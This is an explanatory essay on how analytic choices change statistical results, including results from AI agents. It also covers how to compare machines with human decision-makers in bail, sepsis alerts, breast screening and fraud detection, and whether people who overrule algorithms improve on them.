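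The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison, even when the data and the reported result stay the same. If 500 of the 1,000 analyses use recent arrivals, 500 use the number of immigrants already present, and all 30 extreme results come from the first group, the one-sided m-value is 0.03. If the agents had instead produced 900 analyses with recent arrivals and 100 with the other measure, the same 6% rate of extreme results among the recent-arrivals analyses would give 54 extreme results and an m-value of 0.054. With the proportions reversed, the m-value would be 0.006.

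For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected over 6,000 analyses for about $100 from agents given pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral prompts. Of the 4,392 analyses that remained after review, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the results ran from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones, a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

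Miao and colleagues then compared 897 analyses by human teams with this collection of agents' analyses. If the human analyses were typical of the collection, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, in which researchers publish the analyses that gave striking results.

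That is possible, but the human teams may also have used methods that the agents neglected. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried, and an unfamiliar method can give an unusual result without anybody having selected it. When the researchers rebuilt the collection with Codex, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. The two agents therefore produce similar collections, but both could be missing the same human methods.

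A low m-value also doesn't make a result wrong. In the earlier example of smoking and infant deaths, adjusting for birthweight was a mistake. If most analysts made it and reviewers let it pass, the correct analysis would have a low m-value.

### Running all the defensible analyses

Researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams can list the defensible analytic choices themselves and run every combination. This is called multiverse analysis, and a chart of the results in order of size is called a specification curve. APS's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that Silberzahn and colleagues recommended both methods. The work used to be laborious. A researcher who overlooked a choice in the original analysis may also leave it off the list.

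Gao and Xiao divided the work among agents. One lists the possible choices in a published study, and a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this system to ten studies from a management journal, for $28 to $96 each. It reproduced the original estimate in every case and then produced 1,755 alternatives. The table shows five of the ten studies, which Gao and Xiao identify only by letter.

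| Study | Alternatives with the published direction | Alternatives with the published direction that were also significant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% |
| J | 93% | 47% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| E | 22% | 0% |

All 216 alternative analyses of study A agreed on the direction of the effect, which gives the study some support, although the typical effect was only about half the published size. In study C, the direction also held, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. The policy had applied to whole regions, but the original analysis calculated uncertainty as if smaller units within them were more independent than they were. Calculating it by region raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150. The checking agent rated the original method invalid, so the change was more a correction than a difference of opinion.

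However, counting how many analyses support a conclusion can mislead. In study J, 91 of the alternative analyses, nearly half, supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred. Something other than the supposed cause must have been producing it, so even a large majority of such analyses would be no more convincing than one.

Five of the ten papers contain a specific claim about the soundness of their analysis that did not hold when the agents tested it on the paper's own data. Gao and Xiao did not select all ten studies at random, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

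The results also depend on which choices the first two agents treat as defensible. When an OpenAI model repeated the whole procedure, its overall verdict matched the first system's on six of the ten studies. On one of the other four, it did not propose a control that the first system had included in every analysis, and 46% of the alternatives supported the published conclusion, instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of choices from several models. People who know the subject could add choices that all the models miss.

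### Agreement is not correctness

When several answers are defensible, there may be no single correct answer to score an analyst against. Nearly all the Codex agents counted shares, so they would score higher on a test of consistency than a group of economists who split between shares and dollars. They would not be any more correct, and their agreement would make the choice harder to notice because nobody would be arguing for dollars.

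A single report, whether written by a person or a machine, doesn't show how much results vary between analysts. A client who commissioned one of the 29 red-card analyses at random would have had a 31% chance of reading that there was no significant bias, without learning that most other teams disagreed. Hiring 28 more teams is rarely practical, but one of Miao's agent runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a client who uses agents can afford enough runs to see the range of results.

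The low price also makes it easy to rerun an analysis until it gives the answer someone wants. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in only 10% of its neutral runs. If that rate held, someone who ran the agent 20 times with a neutral prompt would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting that conclusion at least once. They could then publish only that run, with working code and a sensible explanation of its methods. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their code and data, but the prompt here would look neutral, so readers would also need to know about the other 19 runs.

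More precise questions can reduce the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the details the team had left unstated made little difference. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the middle half of the trading-volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that measured volume in the same unit, either shares or dollars, it spanned no more than 0.25 points.

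## What evidence would show which of them is more reliable?

Analysts can agree and still be wrong, so evidence of reliability has to come from outcomes that could have proved the person or the machine wrong. Those outcomes are often missing because earlier decisions affect what anyone can observe.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

The person and the machine should handle the same cases, or cases that a researcher has divided between them at random. If an insurer gives its investigators only the claims to which its model assigns a fraud probability near 50%, the investigators will make more errors than the model makes on the easy claims, even if they are better at spotting fraud.

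A researcher testing whether a judge or a machine combines facts better should give both the same file. If the question is which of them a court should rely on, the judge should also see the defendant, as at a real hearing.

Neither the machine's judgement nor the human's should define the correct answer, but this is hard to achieve in medicine. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of the Epic Sepsis Model and counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A case that nobody treated therefore didn't count as missed. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later made the alert look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that alerts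 did not often have this effect.

Courts have a similar problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls a new arrest a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. An arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the defendant did.

The score should also reflect how much harm each error does. One way is to add up the two kinds of error with a weight:

$$\text{risk} = \text{share of false negatives} + \ell \times \text{share of false positives}.$$

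The weight $\ell$ is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. Suppose a machine gives false negatives in 4% of cases and false positives in 10%, while a person gives false negatives in 6% and false positives in 5%. If both errors are equally harmful, the person does better, with a weighted total of 11 errors per 100 cases against the machine's 14. If a false positive does only a fifth as much harm as a false negative, the machine does better, with a total of 6 against 7. The ranking changes at $\ell = 0.4$, so researchers should set the weight before they see the results.

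The human baseline should come from several people who do the job, working with their usual tools and the time they usually have. Online recruits can show how hard a prediction is, but a court would not use them in place of a risk tool.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others, because an accurate tool may still predict less well than an experienced judge, and a tool that predicts better than the judge won't change decisions if the judge ignores it.

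### When past decisions hide the outcomes

Court records show whom judges released and what those people did next, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. This gap, known as the selective labels problem, makes it hard to test a risk algorithm using those records.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released miss a court date or commit a new crime, a failure rate of 20%. An algorithm would also have released 700 people, but not quite the same ones.

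| Who would release them | Defendants | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 600 | 100 |
| Judge only | 100 | 40 |
| Algorithm only | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither | 200 | Not needed |

The algorithm's failure rate is 100/700, or 14%, if none of the 100 people in the third row would have failed, and 200/700, or 29%, if all of them would have. The algorithm has a lower failure rate than the judge only if fewer than 40 would have failed, and there is no way to tell from the records whether that is so.

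Estimating how the 100 detained people would have behaved from released people with similar records may give the wrong answer, because the judge may have detained them for a reason missing from the file, such as a threat made in court. If 25% of the similar released people failed, the algorithm's estimated failure rate is 125/700, or 18%, which is lower than the judge's. But if half of the 100 would have failed, the algorithm's true rate is 21%, which is higher than the judge's.

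*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single answer from such records instead of a range. Among people with the same recorded facts, those with hidden outcomes must resemble those with known outcomes, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. The first condition fails if the judge acts on relevant facts that are missing from the records.

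*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that many organisations that screen people can't tell from their records whether some of their decisions were right. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an insurer rarely learns whether a claim it paid without question was fraudulent.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018). They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk and tested it on cases not used in training.

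One method for comparing an algorithm with judges uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 180 fail. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 140 fail. The algorithm then chooses the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 800 to detain. If 65 of those 100 failed, detaining them leaves 700 people released and 115 failures, which is fewer than the strict judge's 140 at the same release rate. All the outcomes in this comparison are known because the lenient judge released all 800.

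Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges, and their defendants missed court 18.7% less often. Jailing the lenient judges' defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 6.3 points more jailing. Jailing the full 13.0 points more in that order would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%. The stricter judges had jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than working down from the most dangerous.

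This result depends on strict and lenient judges seeing similar defendants. Cases went to whoever was working in the courtroom at the time, and within the same court and period the defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency, though nobody can check whether their unrecorded characteristics did. The result also depends on the lenient judges having no special talent for detaining the right people. If they had one, the algorithm would get credit for their skill, because in the example it starts from 800 people whom the lenient judge has already screened. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such a talent and found no sign of it.

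Their best-known figures need a stronger assumption, that people whom judges jailed would have behaved like similar people whom judges released. In a simulation where every judge follows the algorithm, they estimate that about 25% fewer defendants would have missed court with no more people in jail, or that the jail population could have fallen by about 42% with no more missed court dates. The assumption is needed because the algorithm would release many people whom judges had jailed. They report that the gains hold even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see and the data could not show.

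Judges may also care about things the model was not predicting. The researchers checked some of these and found that the simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The results were similar in a second dataset, which covered 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties. The comparison with stricter judges is therefore good evidence that the judges ranked defendants badly, but it is uncertain how much a real reform would gain.

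### A randomised trial of a risk score

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a randomly chosen half of them, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on a person's age and criminal history, with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. For the other half, the judge decided without the PSA.

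Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but the random split still makes it possible to compare the judge's error rates with and without the score. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of those 750, so 150 get cash bail unnecessarily. With the score, the judge releases 620, so 130 do. Nobody can count the 150 or the 130, because nobody knows the total of 750. But random assignment makes that total about the same in both groups, so 20 more correct releases mean about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails.

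In symbols, with FP for the share of false positives and TN for the share of correct releases,

$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}.$$

The records contain everything on the right-hand side and the number of people who failed after release, which gives the false negatives.

The judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it. But seeing the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

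The PSA never decided a case alone, so its performance can only be given as a range. In the 943 cases where the judge was not shown the score, the PSA's recommendation differed from the judge's decision 284 times. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, and the records show what happened next. The uncertainty comes from the other 89, in which the PSA recommended release and the judge required cash bail. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results given those missing outcomes, and used the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

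Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who commits a crime. If it does less harm than that, the data could not show which was better. In the longer 2024 version of the study, which covers all three outcomes, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge, but it is too old to show what current models would do.

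The PSA may be harsher than the judge partly because of policy. In cases the judge decided without seeing the score, the PSA would have required cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge required it 25.2% of the time. A county could lower the first figure by changing the rule that turns scores into recommendations. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and a model at the same jailing rate, which separates the ranking of defendants from the choice of how many to detain. The two studies are compatible because they tested different tools in different courts, and only the New York study held the jailing rate fixed.

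The trial is strong evidence about what happened when particular judges in Dane County saw the score, but the results are interim and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases. The analysis also assumes that seeing the score in one case did not affect a judge's decisions in later ones. If judges learned from the score and applied what they learned to all their cases, the trial would underestimate the score's effect.

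### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Cases that everyone missed are easier to find in breast screening, because an undetected cancer usually becomes apparent later. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the Swedish MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

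In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University, which helped to fund the trial, says that in the AI-supported version, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The result met the trial's test of non-inferiority, which requires that a new method be no worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance.

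That rate is 12% lower, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The evidence on detection is stronger. Standard reading found 73.8% of the cancers, and epocrates reports a significantly higher share with AI support. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. An earlier analysis found that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

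A screening programme like the Swedish one therefore has good evidence that it can adopt this way of working without missing more cancers. The trial can't show whether the software would do as well alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also tested the risk scores and the markings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its result is for interval cancers rather than deaths, which take much longer to measure.

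### Why a good test result may not carry over

The first Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018, but the independent test in which it missed two-thirds of cases appeared only in 2021. Later tests had very mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

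Wong and colleagues list some likely causes. The model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Its developers also used a different definition of sepsis from the clinical one, and the patterns the model learned from some hospitals didn't fit others.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust with its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and compared it with the first version on the same patients.

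| Measure | Range across the four health systems |
|---|---|
| AUC, first version | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| AUC, second version | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases, second version | 14 to 37 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, second version | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better everywhere, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than it expected. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all cases there.

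Even if a model works equally well in two hospitals, its alerts can be correct much more often in one than in the other. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 60 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives 36 correct alerts and 94 false ones, so 28% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% are correct.

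Language models' training data may also include the test. If 30% of the questions and answers were in the training data, a model that can really solve 60% of such problems might get all of the ones it had seen right and 60% of the rest. It would score 72%, and its user would discover the 12-point shortfall only on new work. Something similar may explain why coding agents scored lower on published papers when the titles and authors' names were removed. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping their datasets private.

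### How many cases are enough

A test without a single failure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a machine fails at a rate $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no failures in 3,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After only 100 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%. A single failure in 3,000 cases raises the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

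The test cases have to be independent and typical of the work. Running an AI agent 3,000 times on one dataset measures how much its answers vary between runs, but gives very little evidence of how often it would be wrong on other datasets.

Comparing two error rates takes more cases. The table gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold.

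| Error rates to tell apart | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | About 47,000 |

One method makes half as many errors as the other in every row, but the number of cases needed grows tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer. Smaller differences between the methods take even more cases to detect. The Swedish trial would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the 12% difference in interval cancers.

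Testing the machine and the person on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed to compare them. If the machine errs on 0.5% of cases and the person errs on those same cases plus another 0.5%, about 1,600 shared cases are enough to show that the machine is more reliable. If their errors are unrelated, using the same cases barely reduces the number needed.

### Studies that could settle a claim

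Suppose an insurer says its fraud model is better than its investigators at choosing which claims to investigate. Before testing this, the insurer should write down which version of the model it means, what each kind of error costs and how many claims each side may select. If both must select 5% of claims, neither can look better merely by selecting more or fewer than the other.

The cheapest study tests the model on old claims that arrived after its training data ended. The insurer knows the true outcome only for claims that were investigated, a problem called selective labels, so it can calculate only a range for the model's performance. If the model does worse than the investigators even at the favourable end of that range, the insurer doesn't need a further study.

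An insurer can compare a fraud-detection model with its claims staff by running the model on new claims without showing anyone in the claims department the scores. A separate team investigates every claim that the model or the staff flagged, without knowing which of them flagged it. The team also investigates a random sample of the claims that neither flagged. If it checks 3,000 of those and finds no fraud, the rate of fraud among unflagged claims is probably below 1 in 1,000.

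A silent run can't show how investigators would react to the scores, or whether fraudsters would adapt. For that, the insurer needs a trial that randomly assigns claims to investigators alone, the model alone, or investigators who can see the model's scores. If its main worry is wrongly refusing honest claims, it needs about 4,700 honest claims in each group to tell a refusal rate of 1% from 0.5%. Another insurer would have to repeat at least the silent run on its own customers, and so would the first one after a major change to the model.

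AI agents that carry out whole analyses need a different initial test, because often no later event reveals the right answer. Researchers can build realistic datasets with a known effect, as the organisers of the 2016 statistics competition did, and keep them private until the test. They would give the same data, question and deadline to statisticians who do such work professionally and to an agent that can run and correct its own code. They would need many datasets to measure rare but serious errors, and several runs on each to see how much the agent's answers vary. If the agent did well, an employer could then randomly assign real projects to the agent or to its usual analysts, and have independent auditors check the results without knowing who produced them.

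## Does a person who can overrule a machine improve its decisions?

Courts, hospitals and banks often show a machine's recommendation to a person, who can accept it or override it with their own decision. An override can correct a mistake by the machine, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In many experiments, people made the second kind of override so often that the machine would have done better without them.

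### When an override helps

Overrides raise accuracy if the person is right more often than the machine on the cases the person overrules. Their accuracy on the other cases makes no difference, because the machine's answer stands in those cases.

Suppose a machine is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. One person overrules 20 of them, of which the machine had 14 right. Those 14 become wrong and the other 6 become right, so the pair scores 82. Another person overrules only 5, of which the machine had 1 right, and the pair scores 93. In general, if the machine is right on $A$ cases and a person overrules $n$, of which the machine had $k$ right, the pair is right on

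$$A + n - 2k.$$

When there are two options, letting a person overrule a machine improves accuracy only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Meehl set this test for people who claim to spot "broken legs", the unusual facts that make a machine's prediction wrong. With more than two options, the test is harder to pass because an override can replace one wrong answer with another.

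A person who overrules a machine has to be right half the time to break even. If the machine is wrong on 10% of cases, someone who overruled it at random would be right only 10% of the time. To break even, they would have to pick out cases where errors are five times as common as usual. If the machine were wrong on only 2% of cases, errors would have to be 25 times as common. A person who improves a mediocre machine's decisions may therefore make a good machine's decisions worse.

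The break-even point also moves when the two kinds of error have different costs. In the earlier insurance example, investigating a €400 claim costs €50, so it is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 12.5%. An investigator who looks into claims that the model cleared therefore needs to find fraud in only one in eight of them, while at least seven in eight of the flagged claims that an investigator pays need to be honest.

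Few people know how often their overrides are right. An evaluator needs about 190 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a person who is right 60% of the time from one who is tossing a coin. Someone who overrules the machine in five cases a month would need more than three years to reach that number, or longer if some outcomes are unknown because of selective labels.

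### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about people who could overrule a machine.

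The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. The 0.23 figure varied a great deal.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
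| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

One of the pooled studies used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, so people overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly.

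The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. It measures them against whichever scored higher in each experiment, the human or the AI, and that higher score may be partly luck. A manager who had to choose between the two in advance would sometimes choose wrongly. Even so, a loss of half a standard deviation when the AI is better is too large to dismiss.

Most of these systems were older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

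The newer analysis is weaker evidence in some respects. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage, and the agents may have misread others. It also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it provides little evidence about models released in 2026. The two analyses have the same main result but differ on whether explanations from the AI help. Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

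People may also need practice to learn when a machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that most ignored features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they were right. People and machines together seemed to do better in the studies that gave this feedback, but the evidence is tentative.

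### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts not used in the scores, such as a description of the charge, the defendant's address and notes from a court officer. Judges usually decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes.

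In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. A judge might overrule a recommendation simply because they are more lenient or stricter than the people who designed the recommendations, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. A release counted as a failure if the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again before the case ended.

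The researchers got around the selective labels problem by comparing judges, who were assigned cases more or less at random. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, and the researchers used the trend across judges to estimate what the failure rate would be if a judge released them all.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (with a wide margin of error) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

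The overall failure rates support the same conclusion. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those failed. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have failed. These figures imply that about 9% of the defendants they jailed would have failed if released, a lower rate than among those they let out. The estimate for the jailed group is rough and the true figure could be around 20%, but even then the judges would have barely separated dangerous defendants from safe ones.

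Angelova and colleagues also weighted each failure by the harm it did to society, since judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more people missed court dates. By this measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They assumed that the trend across judges holds for people whom most judges would jail, and they got similar results with several other estimation methods.

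### What the better judges do differently

The remaining 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true number could be zero. Judges do seem to differ in skill, though, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half.

The researchers sorted the judges into a better and a worse group. The better group's failure rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the worse group's was 3.5 points above it. Some of that gap is probably luck, since the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare them. The better judges overruled the algorithm at least as often as the worse ones and had no more experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

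The two groups overruled the algorithm for defendants who looked much the same on paper. To find out why the groups' results differed, the researchers modelled each group's decisions using the facts the algorithm used, much as Dawes had done with clinical psychologists. The model of the worse judges outperformed the judges themselves, so whatever else they considered was mostly noise. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they knew something useful that was missing from the score.

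The worse judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address or a missing phone number, neither of which predicted failure particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whom court officers had marked as a threat, although those notes did predict failure. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

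Better judges also reacted less to irrelevant events. One such event was hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges' advantage may come partly from the conditions they set and not only from prediction. They were more likely to order supervision or drug treatment and less likely to require money bail. If treatment prevented some failures, these judges improved outcomes by choosing a better action, which an algorithm that recommends only release or detention cannot do.

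A court would find it hard to let only the good judges overrule the algorithm. The data were good enough to estimate what share of judges did better, but usually too noisy to identify them.

### Radiologists with an AI prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of advice more directly by controlling who received it. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists were randomly assigned to see the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that was not given the clinical histories.

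The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. This avoids the problem of selective labels, but a radiologist who noticed something all five had missed would be marked wrong.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, and they took about 4% longer. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

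The gains and losses cancelled out on average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition almost no chance of being present. It made them less accurate when the prediction was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People who accept bad advice are over-relying on a machine, and those who reject good advice are under-relying on it. The radiologists made both errors, and Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a model of the way people update a probability:

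$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's prediction and $p$ is the probability afterwards. $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, where zero means uninformative. An ideal reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and count in $E$ only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also behaved as if all of the AI's evidence were new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

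Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence taken alone would multiply the odds by four. If that evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, the probability should rise to 50%. If it comes from a shadow the radiologist has already considered, the probability should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

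To see how much harm this did, the researchers measured error as the gap between a stated probability and the specialists' verdict. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a condition that was absent made an error of 0.30. In about a quarter of assessments, the AI's prediction was at least as informative as it would seem to someone who ignored the overlap, and seeing it reduced the average error by 0.095. In a further 23%, the overlap meant that the prediction should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction, and seeing it increased the error by 0.042. Radiologists relied too much on the AI in these cases, although on the whole they paid it too little attention. Advice may also make people search less carefully, which could be why researchers using ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors than those working without it.

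The best-known evidence of under-reliance is a set of experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who named the effect "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In one experiment, people forecast how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were.

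These people saw a series of forecasts, but in daily work a single memorable mistake may have the same effect. One mistake should not count for much, because it is weak evidence of how accurate a machine is. A machine that is right 80% of the time is only twice as likely to fail on a given case as one that is right 90% of the time.

People may also follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the recommendations had this effect even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to more than information about risk. Albright argues that a recommendation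 changes a decision's downsides for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had supported.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits afterwards. The rate of failures barely changed throughout, so the public pressure that made judges follow the algorithm more often did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

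### Ways of dividing the work

In the most common arrangement, a person reviews every case with the machine's recommendation in view. This arrangement also has the most discouraging evidence, since the bail judges used it and nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested it. It works best where the person is already better than the machine, as with the birds. Where the machine is better, the person has many more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

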